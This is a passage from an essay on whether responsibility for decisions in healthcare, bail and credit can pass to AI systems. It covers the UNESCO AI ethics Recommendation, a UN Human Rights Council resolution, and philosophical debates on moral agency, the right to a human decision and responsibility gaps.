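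Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to an AI system "in limited contexts", but they remain responsible if they do. It excludes life-and-death decisions only "as a rule", which leaves room for a device such as an implanted defibrillator that has to shock a failing heart within seconds. Paragraph 26 has no such qualification, so the two paragraphs differ slightly on emergencies.

Paragraph 123(e), on health, is stricter than paragraph 36. It says states should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI only assisting. Under this rule, a health service should not let software diagnose even athlete's foot by itself, although the stakes are low and paragraph 36 would otherwise allow it.

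How much the medical rule forbids depends on what counts as a final decision. An automated insulin pump adjusts a patient's dose every few minutes, often while the patient is asleep. If each adjustment is a final decision, the rule bans AI-controlled pumps, which would be a bad result because no doctor could sit beside every patient all night. On a looser reading, the final decision is the doctor's choice of the pump and its settings. But that reading would also let a hospital director approve a fully automated diagnostic system once and call every later diagnosis a human decision, so the word "always" would have no effect.

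The modelled version of the German screening programme, in which nobody reads the scans tagged "normal", raises the same difficulty. If telling a woman that her scan is clear amounts to a diagnosis, paragraph 123(e) rules this version out. If screening only separates women who need more tests from those who don't, nobody has made a diagnosis yet, but the programme would still have to address paragraph 26, because a missed cancer can kill.

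Paragraph 11 calls for an assessment of the context when principles are in tension, and paragraph 140 calls for the Recommendation to be read as a whole, but neither settles whether paragraph 36 or paragraph 123(e) prevails. The document's structure is more helpful, because paragraph 36 belongs to the principles and 123(e) to the policy actions, which put the principles into operation according to paragraph 48. Lawyers also commonly let a specific rule prevail over a general one. On the best reading, then, the freedom to delegate exists outside medicine, but governments agreed to give up most of it within medicine.

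The UNESCO Recommendation does not explain why it protects a patient with athlete's foot more strictly than a family that software has refused a mortgage, which is odd. The aim may be to keep a person at the patient's side, since paragraph 123(e) mentions "human care" together with the final decision, and paragraph 121 stresses patients' relationships with their families and with staff. It would then make sense to apply the rule to minor illnesses as well. But this aim supports having a nurse or doctor talk to the patient much more than it supports requiring a radiologist in another building to confirm every scan.

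### Healthcare and the courts by name, credit by implication

Under paragraph 62, states should set up independent monitoring of AI that they acquire for uses sensitive to human rights, such as law enforcement, welfare, employment, the media, healthcare and the judiciary. This follows from paragraph 35, where human oversight means "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. A data protection authority that examines a year of bail scores is therefore exercising human oversight, even though it takes no part in decisions about individual defendants.

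Paragraph 63 adds safeguards for judges who use AI, including protection of judicial independence and of "the principle of human oversight". The 2020 draft only asked courts in general terms to uphold that principle. Paragraph 123(e) reserves every diagnosis for a human, but paragraph 63 does not do the same for every judicial decision. A court that wanted software to settle disputes over parking fines could argue that such rulings are easy to reverse on appeal, and that officials who monitor the system provide the oversight. Since the Recommendation, UNESCO has written separate guidelines for courts.

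The adopted text does not contain the words "credit", "loan" or "bank". The draft mentioned banks only in a list of development banks that UNESCO might work with, and the negotiators deleted that list. Paragraph 62 would not cover most lending anyway, because it applies to systems that states acquire, and most lenders are private.

The omission may partly reflect UNESCO's mandate, which centres on education, science, culture and communication. Paragraph 1 limits the Recommendation to issues within that mandate. This cannot be the whole explanation, since policing and welfare are not central to the mandate either.

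The Recommendation's closest specific references to credit decisions are to consumer protection, in paragraphs 2 and 120, and to "social scoring", which states and companies should avoid under paragraph 26. The Recommendation does not define social scoring, but the term usually describes rating people's general conduct or trustworthiness. A credit score based on repayment history is unlikely to count, but one that penalized applicants for their friends or shopping habits would come closer.

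A borrower must otherwise rely on paragraphs that apply to everyone. Paragraph 29 calls for an effective remedy against discrimination and biased algorithmic decisions. Paragraph 40 calls for a meaningful explanation unless the effect on a person is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. Paragraph 38 is the most useful because it expressly includes private companies among those that should have an employee who can correct a decision.

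Paragraph 38 grants reasons and a review only for decisions that affect a person's "rights and freedoms", and nobody has a general right to a loan. A refusal because of race would affect the right to equal treatment, but the applicant often cannot tell that race played a part until the bank gives its reasons. The bank could withhold them by claiming that no right was at stake. A national law based on paragraph 38 would work better if it dropped this condition for credit decisions and required banks to give reasons for every refusal.

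### Putting the Recommendation into practice

UNESCO promised governments two tools. The readiness assessment helps a country examine its laws, infrastructure, education and other conditions for using AI ethically. The ethical impact assessment is for examining a particular system. If a health ministry wanted to buy emergency triage software, for example, officials would list the likely benefits and risks, pay special attention to vulnerable patients, test the software in real conditions if necessary, arrange an outside review, and then monitor the software in use.

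UNESCO published both tools in 2023 and has since carried out readiness assessments with dozens of governments. The number of assessments is a poor measure of success, because a government can complete one without any hospital, court or bank changing what it does. Participation is also optional, so the countries that take part are likely to be those already inclined to act. Russia argued that both tools should be available only on request and that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other members disagreed, but pointed out that paragraph 49 already offered the readiness assessment only to "interested" states.

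The draft proposed that UNESCO's reporting on national policies include "the publication of a comparative index", which would have put some outside pressure on governments by letting citizens see how their own compared with others. The adopted text omits both the index and the draft's proposal for an international legal framework for cooperation on AI.

The United States attended the 2021 negotiation as an observer because it was not then a UNESCO member. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that it would leave again. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after a country gives notice, so this one takes effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO will lose money and influence, but little will change for an American defendant or borrower, because neither Dane County's court nor any US bank had to follow the Recommendation while the country was a member.

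On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on artificial intelligence and human rights without a vote. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. Four earlier resolutions dealt with digital technologies more broadly. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, reports that Bangladesh led the initiative with other countries of the Global South, which wanted to keep a few actors from holding all the technical capacity.

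The resolution's preamble refers to UNESCO's work and calls for "meaningful human oversight", transparency, accountability and access to effective remedies. The Council asks states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. Because a preamble sets out aims, its mention of oversight gives governments little idea of what a reviewer needs. The Council's resolutions also do not bind states.

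Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. So do the campaign groups whose reactions appear in the International Service for Human Rights' *HRC63* (2026). They approve of the resolution's attention to economic and social rights but wanted stronger language on how AI increases harm to historically marginalised groups, and more on surveillance. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had set a more demanding agenda when the session opened. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that he urged governments to agree on common limits for AI and establish independent verification of its safety.

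### Whether voluntary principles change anything

A sceptic could find signs of weakness at nearly every stage of this history. Governments replaced "must" with "should", dropped the index that would have exposed inaction, and stated explicitly that they could ignore the whole text. A bank that automates refusals and never appoints anyone to correct them faces no penalty under paragraph 38. Worse, a government might cite its readiness assessment as proof that it has dealt with the problem, and delay legislation.

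When delegates discussed the role of businesses, some wanted softer language. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, the consensus was against weakening the text too much, partly because governments had just agreed that the Recommendation was voluntary. Governments might never have accepted "always" in the rule on diagnosis if it had bound them. A treaty on the same subject could easily have been vaguer or attracted far fewer countries.

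The Recommendation also rests on human rights law, which, unlike the Recommendation, binds states. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on what that law already requires of governments throughout an AI system's life. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report's central idea as human rights due diligence, which means looking for likely harms and dealing with them. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* notes that these duties apply when states buy or operate AI as well as when they develop it. A court system that adopts a bail algorithm without checking for discrimination may therefore break a treaty. These duties help defendants and public hospital patients more than borrowers, because human rights treaties bind states directly but private banks only through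 national law.

Supporters of voluntary principles can also argue that such principles prepare the way for legislation. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the UN's working group on business and human rights has observed that states are increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws on AI. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the guidelines caused the laws. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, so the Recommendation can hardly have prompted it. The Recommendation is more likely to influence countries that are writing their first AI law and want wording that other governments have already accepted. Even there, legislators who copied paragraphs 35 and 36 would establish that someone must answer for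 a decision, but would still have to decide who, to whom and with what penalty.

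## The argument against handing moral agency to an algorithm

The UNESCO Recommendation states that AI can never replace human responsibility. The argument behind this principle is decades older. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it famous in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had earlier written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem, but many people took it for a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language.

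Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he objected to letting computers make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, a computation that someone can program, from choosing, which takes judgement. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that a computer might well reach correct rulings, but on a basis no one should accept.

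*Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, retells Weizenbaum's story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel a moral objection was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Weizenbaum was partly worried about people like these, who turn a moral question into a technical one and then solve that instead.

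The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury later called a related worry "moral outsourcing". As SiliconANGLE (2019) reported, she used the phrase for people who feel like cogs in a large organisation and pass their responsibility on to the whole. She now uses it mainly for blaming technology for what people decide. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she insists that "AI isn't doing anything", and that if patients lose medical coverage, people are to blame. Both uses can apply to the same case, since a bank employee can blame both the software and the department that bought it.

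*Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023) applies the term "moral outsourcing" to the arrest of Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia stopped on theft warrants from Louisiana after facial recognition software had wrongly matched him. Police officers chose to seek a warrant on the strength of that match. In P&G Signal's *Human Intelligence at the Core* (2023), Chowdhury compares AI to a car, which is not responsible for a motorway pile-up. The comparison fits a credit model less well, because nobody steers the model through each application, so the argument also has to show who is in the driver's position.

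### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a court clerk types a defendant's age as 19 when he is 49. The court's risk tool counts youth against him, his score rises, and the judge sets cash bail that he cannot pay. At least four kinds of responsibility are at stake:

- **Causal responsibility** is having contributed to the outcome. The clerk, the software and the judge all did.
- **Answerability** is being open to a justified demand for one's reasons. The defendant can demand the judge's.
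- **Blameworthiness** is deserving criticism. The clerk may deserve little for one slip in a long day. The judge may deserve more, because she had a middle-aged man in front of her and a form that gave his age as 19.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. American judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so this judge could be both answerable and to blame without being liable.

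Liability can also exist without blame. The philosopher Christian List suggests strict liability for some AI systems, as in the food industry, so that an owner would pay for harm even if nobody was at fault.

Blame has stricter requirements. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements (moral agency), have the information it needs to assess its choices or reasonable access to it (knowledge), and be able to choose between its options (control). The judge meets the knowledge condition even if she believed that the defendant was 19, because she could have asked him. She would have a better excuse if the court's procedure gave her only a final score and a silent video link, and part of the blame would then belong to whoever designed the procedure.

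### The argument in four premises

The case against handing moral agency to an algorithm can now be set out as follows:

1. Decisions about treatment, detention and credit are moral judgements that the decision-maker owes to the person affected.
2. Whoever makes such a judgement must be able to answer for it.
3. Algorithms cannot answer.
4. People who delegate a task remain responsible for what they delegate.

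Therefore neither the judgement nor the responsibility can pass to an algorithm.

This conclusion has two parts. Premises 1, 2 and 3 support the claim that a person must make the decision, and premises 3 and 4 support the claim that a person must answer for it.

### Prediction, rules and judgement

Premise 1 is too broad, because much of the work in all three fields is prediction or diagnosis. Whether a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour is a question of fact, and so is whether a borrower will repay. But data cannot settle whether a 20% chance of missing court justifies jailing a man, or where to set a screening threshold.

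In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) defend something close to premise 1. They argue that decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations, in reply to people who think human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. That seems true of sentencing, but many decisions about humans simply apply a rule. Where the voting age is 18, a 17-year-old cannot vote however mature she is, and few people think the state owes her an official's assessment of her maturity. Legislators made the moral judgement when they chose the age, much as a bank's managers make one when they set a cut-off for lending.

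Aziz Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that, because people shape every system in advance, a right to a human decision only means something if it requires human judgement *after* the system has classified the person. He compares this to the legal distinction between rules and standards. Drivers know what a rule such as a speed limit requires before they set out, but a court decides what a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" requires after looking at what the driver did.

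On this reading, premise 1 means that some decisions need a standard. This is plausible where the relevant facts are too varied to list beforehand. For example, a defendant may be the only carer for a disabled child, or a patient may prefer six good months to two bad years. It is much less plausible for reading a screening scan or deciding on a small loan with published terms.

Huq draws a similar boundary on technical grounds. He thinks machine decisions are feasible where there are many cases and enough historical data to predict well. This includes welfare, hiring and the predictions behind bail and sentencing, but excludes much of what trials decide. In his view, someone subjected to an algorithm's verdict on a question of values may legitimately complain that the method doesn't suit the question, a problem that greater accuracy would not fix.

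### Acting for the right reasons

Premise 2 could mean only that someone can give good reasons for a decision, or it could mean that the decision-maker must have acted on those reasons. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended the stricter requirement in 2015, writing about autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, they argued that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

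Purves, Jenkins and Strawser drew their intuition from cases like a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of racial hatred. Most people would want him out of the army, even though every shot is lawful. Something is similarly wrong with a judge who detains only dangerous defendants but does so out of contempt for them. The three philosophers accepted that other considerations, such as machines making significantly fewer mistakes, could outweigh the objection.

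A weakness of this example is that it compares a bad motive with a good one, while a machine presumably has no motive. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that because real soldiers do not always act well, it may be morally better to send a weapon that *cannot* act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. A defendant could make the same argument about a judge who might be prejudiced. Preferring humans solely because of their reasons for acting makes sense if they always act for the right ones.

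Others doubt that the argument should rest on reasons or responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of some killer robots and deny that the crucial moral question is one of responsibility. In a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins themselves acknowledged that critics have found it hard to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally different, and looked for the source of that concern.

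Outcomes matter more in some decisions than in others. A woman with a tumour needs a radiologist who will find it, and she would be unwise to choose a kinder one who misses more cancers. But when a court punishes a man, it condemns what he did, so its reasons are part of the punishment. If the judge had no reasons, or had ugly ones, the man has grounds for complaint even if the sentence was the right length.

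The weaker version of premise 2 requires only that someone can give the reasons for a decision, and that person need not be the one who applied the rule. A clerk who turns away a 17-year-old voter doesn't have to defend the voting age, because legislators can. This version is more accurate, but the argument then no longer shows that a person must make each decision, since a bank's directors could answer for a model that decides alone.

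### Could an algorithm answer?

Premise 3 depends on what moral agency involves. Brey (2014) finds three features in the usual definitions of a moral agent: it can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to follow moral standards; and it is responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a far more inclusive definition. An agent is anything that responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its own state without a prompt (autonomy) and can change the rules by which it does so (adaptability). Whether something qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features the observer chooses to look at. They then define morality as a threshold on those features. Suppose the threshold for a bank's self-updating model is that no refusal may depend on an applicant's religion.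 The model is morally good in their sense if it never crosses that line, and evil if it crosses it even once.

This is consistent with premise 3 because Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility. Their "mind-less" agents can do evil without being responsible for it, so an applicant refused because of her religion would still have to find a person to question. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* goes further and denies that a system running on a table it cannot modify is a moral agent at all, at least from its designer's point of view. The designer is then fully responsible for its behaviour. The Public Safety Assessment is close to this description because its makers fixed the points for each factor. A model that keeps retraining itself on new loans is a harder case.

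*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives the fullest defence of premise 3. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz considers algorithms something like moral zombies, because they can help and harm without feeling anything. She argues that acting for a moral reason requires valuing something, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it does not know what aching arms feel like. Software that targets poor people with money worries as customers for expensive, low-quality colleges cannot wonder whether this is wrong, and it cannot resign.

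Véliz also argues on practical grounds that if people start to blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and audited them will escape blame and become more reckless. Punishing the machine instead would achieve nothing. Locking a robot in a cell, for example, would punish it only if it valued freedom.

Companies are a difficult case for her main argument because they have no feelings of their own, yet people regularly hold them responsible. List thinks people are right to do so when a company has procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them, such as an ethics committee. Critics can then challenge the company with arguments and get reasoned replies. If an organisation can be a moral agent, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be one. But he says that early AI systems do not come close, and that pursuing a goal falls far short of moral agency.

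In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, either in the agent or in its parts. Her argument therefore avoids a reply open to defenders of Véliz, that companies are made up of people, who do have feelings. She divides moral agency into four capacities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally. Likewise, an entity that has never felt pain could know what causes pain, that those in pain want it to stop and why causing it is wrong. If such an entity harms someone, explains correctly why this was wrong and offers compensation, Semler sees no clear reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know how the harm felt.

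Véliz answers that a moral agent needs some experience of pain and pleasure, though not of every kind. Semler asks why a little first-hand pain should be enough to understand all of morality when complete second-hand knowledge is not. This is a fair challenge that Véliz's account doesn't fully meet. But Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, and she does not count simple chatbots as moral agents.

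Language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, raise new difficulties for both sides of this argument. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody persuades an algorithm with good reasons; people only program it. Today a lawyer can tell such an agent that its draft ignores a precedent and receive a new draft with a defence of the changes, which looks much like responding to reasons. But the defence may have little to do with what produced the first draft, and a system that accepts a good objection may also accept a bad one. It also cannot pay compensation or be removed from office.

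The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to respond appropriately when humans blame them. Such a robot might do better next time, which would be valuable, but the person it harmed would still be waiting for an answer. Premise 3 therefore holds for the systems that hospitals, courts and banks use now. Whether it must hold for every possible machine is an open question, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

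### What delegators keep

When a senior surgeon lets a trainee close a wound, the surgeon is responsible for judging that the trainee was ready, and the trainee is responsible for the stitches. The trainee's responsibility doesn't reduce the surgeon's. If a hospital delegates the task to software instead, the software can't take on the responsibility the trainee had. Either the people involved with the software are responsible for any harm through their own choices, or there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one is responsible.

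Delegating to an institution spreads responsibility differently. A minister who sets up a parole board answers for its powers, appointments and budget, while its members answer for each ruling. In List's account, people can similarly be responsible for operating an AI system, authorising its use or designing it. He doesn't think that helping to create a system is enough to make someone responsible for what it does, just as parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. But he also denies that unpredictability alone is an excuse. A bank may be unable to foresee how its model will treat self-employed applicants, but it knows this when it chooses to use the model on them.

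Premise 4 is therefore right about answerability but needs qualifying about blame. People who delegate decisions can always be asked why they delegated, to what, and with what checks. The law can also make them liable for every harm that results. But they deserve blame only for what they could have known about and changed. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman similarly argues that ordinary moral understanding is enough to determine who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully in war.

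List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives assume full responsibility for them, perhaps backed by insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding because there are other ways to check a system's quality. That objection leaves transferring responsibility to people or companies as the more realistic option.

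Premise 4 does not forbid delegation. A hospital can pay a contractor to wash its sheets and still be responsible for whether they are clean, but a juror may not send a substitute to the trial. Both are responsible, so something other than premise 4 has to explain why certain tasks must be done in person.

### Dignity, role-reversal and Huq's objections

The usual explanation is that dignity entitles a person facing jail to have another person face him and bear responsibility for the decision. Huq finds this idea too vague to support a right. He cites a survey that found five different meanings of "dignity" in US Supreme Court opinions alone, and he thinks such terms become useful only when a fuller moral theory defines them. A defendant might equally find it undignified to be jailed on a tired judge's hunch.

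In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be exposed to judgement in turn, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who votes to convict could one day be the defendant, and this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for machine judges when it also has machine defendants. They want an argument that would hold even if machines judged better, because they expect the common defence of human judges, that humans catch errors which machines miss, to weaken as technology improves.

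One objection to role-reversibility is that a fully automated system already satisfies it, because the officials who write a bail table can be arrested too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that those officials decide for a whole class of people and never have to look at one of them and imagine changing places. Like the right that Huq examines, role-reversibility matters most if the human judgement comes after the classification. It also fits courts better than banks. A loan officer may well need a loan someday, but a lender that refuses a loan isn't exercising the power of a democratic state.

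Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. To restrain harsh punishment, for example, a legislature could cap the sentences a machine may impose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, think no machine could serve one such end, mercy. Their claim has some force, because mercy means sparing someone whom the rule would punish, and a programmed discount for first offenders is just a more lenient rule. It's less clear that mercy must come from the judge who first hears the case, since a human board with the power to reduce machine-imposed sentences could also show it.

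Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual consideration, and harm to society. He concludes that none supports a general right. On accuracy, he notes that American law promises only a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not a correct decision for everyone, and that machines often make fewer errors than people. If a machine's errors fall more heavily on one race, returning to human judges may produce the same pattern with more errors.

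In one of his examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed someone with the power to correct the result, but it doesn't follow that a person should have run the original check. In another example, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure in 2018 and dropped a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city relied on human decisions instead and found far fewer, which left more bad pipes in the ground.

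Huq would replace the right to a human decision with an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese describes the underlying idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly criticises the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. He considers its possible purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to support human agency through other mechanisms as well.

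These critics are persuasive about a general right. But a score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people with a 30% score go on to miss court. Calibration doesn't determine whether a 30% risk is enough to jail someone, so it cannot replace the moral part of the decision. Legislators may still adopt a human right. Shany (2023) finds that broad political support, moral claims and an analysis of the problem have helped justify new human rights in the past.

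### Two judges, one set of rulings

Imagine that two judges, Adams and Brown, receive the same 100 bail cases. Adams reads the files, listens to both sides and decides. Brown gives the files and hearing transcripts to a language model and signs its drafts without reading them. In every case, the two judges issue the same ruling with the same written reasons.

Brown is only a slight exaggeration. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have a system read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases and recommend a ruling. A human referee signs the ruling if they agree with it. Otherwise, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

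Both judges release the same defendants. Both caused their rulings, and a higher court could overturn either judge's rulings. Anyone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer Adams, and might prefer Brown for being quicker.

When a defendant asks for reasons, Adams can explain why she gave so much weight to the police officer's statement. Brown can read out a sentence about the officer's statement, but that sentence played no part in Brown's thinking. Brown's only honest reason is that the software is usually right. That might be a good reason when reading a mammogram, but it is a poor answer to a defendant who wants to know why his job and his children did not count for more.

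Suppose the man adds that the officer has confused him with his brother. Adams can reconsider, but Brown has no view of the case to reconsider, so the ruling stands unless someone gives the model the new fact. The two judges agree on the 100 cases as they happened, but could well disagree if one fact in each were different. The difference between them is therefore partly in whether the decision responds to what the defendant says, and not just a private difference between two minds.

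Engineers could fix that by letting defendants address the model directly. Brown's signature would still mislead defendants, because it implies that a judge considered the case. Brown could correct this by announcing in open court that software makes the rulings, how often it has been wrong, and who will answer for it. Even then, nobody who could ever be in the defendant's position would have looked at his case and concluded that he should be in jail. That's a serious complaint when the state locks someone up, but a weak one when a bank refuses someone a credit card, and it hardly applies when software reads a medical scan.

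Many judges sign opinions that their law clerks drafted, which is acceptable if the judge tests the draft and makes its reasons her own. A judge could treat a machine's draft the same way, though in a difficult case this would take more than a few minutes.

None of these objections defeats the claim that people must answer for decisions made with AI. That claim requires only that today's systems cannot answer for them, and that the people who choose, configure and supervise the systems can. The objections do narrow the claim that people must make the decisions themselves. It holds where a decision depends on weighing one person's liberty or suffering in a way that no one could settle beforehand. This includes detention, punishment and many choices about treatment, but not most scan readings or routine loans. Even where a person must decide, a signature like Brown's would not be enough.

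## Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harms for which no one could fairly be blamed. Fair blame requires knowledge and control, and he doubted that anyone would always have enough of either.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. People who burn their house down with a candle have themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on its maker. In both cases responsibility follows control. His argument about learning machines then goes roughly as follows:

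1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its makers cannot tell from the original program what it will do.
3. Its users cannot tell either. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and a person often cannot supervise a machine that is faster or better informed.
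4. Neither group therefore has enough control to be responsible for everything the machine does.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Therefore some harms will have no one who is fairly responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm can still cause great distress and expense. Matthias points out that no expert is available to check every result, which is why the machine exists. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who chose the less dangerous kind of error and whose system had known limits.

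This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The designers knew that false alarms would happen and preferred them to missed cancers. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that choice, but the designers are still answerable for it, because they can explain it and a patient who received a false alarm is entitled to ask them to.

Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He says that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. But a bank that knows its model wrongly refuses three good applicants in every hundred has chosen to refuse them, even if it can't say which three. Step 2 is also narrow, since it fits a credit model that keeps retraining itself but not the Public Safety Assessment, which uses fixed points.

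### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | A partly automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their decision to other people | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software |
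| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A state's contractor won't disclose why its welfare software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | A manager thinks only about a product's technical benefits |

Responsibility can be hard to assign even without machine learning. Large organisations have long had what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Many people each contribute a little to a harm, and none contributes enough to deserve much blame. Suppose a credit bureau merges the records of two people with the same name, a vendor trains a model without checking for such mergers, and a bank skips a test because the vendor is reputable. Each fault is small, but together they lead to an applicant being refused a mortgage and losing the house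 they wanted to buy.

AI can make this worse by involving more people in a decision and making them harder to identify. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how public agencies used to rely on caseworkers who met citizens and had real discretion. Much of that discretion has passed to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. Citizens never meet these programmers and analysts, many of whom work for private companies.

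Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that making AI explainable, a popular remedy for responsibility gaps, is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Engineers may be able to explain a crash months later even though nobody could have foreseen it. And a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour deserves blame for that decision, whether or not the car's behaviour can be explained. This agrees with List's view that unpredictability alone is no excuse, and it is a good reply to Matthias.

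### Is there really a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that anyone has shown when they occur. He defines a gap as a harm for which nobody is responsible because the system acted autonomously. He imagines an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted. She is still to blame, because she should have tried. The same is true of anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously.

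A gap can therefore arise only if everyone took due care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to specify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. Because careless developers remain blameworthy, his point also answers the worry, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that developers will become careless if nobody can fairly blame them.

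It is hard to know what counts as due care. Simpson and Müller, who defended some killer robots, would accept accidents for which no one is to blame if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this works for bridges, where reasonable precautions are well established, but that the right precautions for AI are still disputed. If engineers decided what those precautions were, they would be judging their own conduct. For a similar reason, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases. Königs's argument is strong wherever a clear standard exists, which is a reason to write standards. He also sets aside the problem of many hands, and it's doubtful that his argument fully covers a harm to which 40 people each contributed through a moment's inattention.

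Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This dispute is mostly about the definition of "responsibility gap", because Königs had already said that if gaps are problematic by definition, then his view is that there are none.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents the argument as a dilemma. If a person is responsible for what a machine did, there is no gap. If no person is responsible and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, there is still no gap, because the demand for someone to blame was mistaken.

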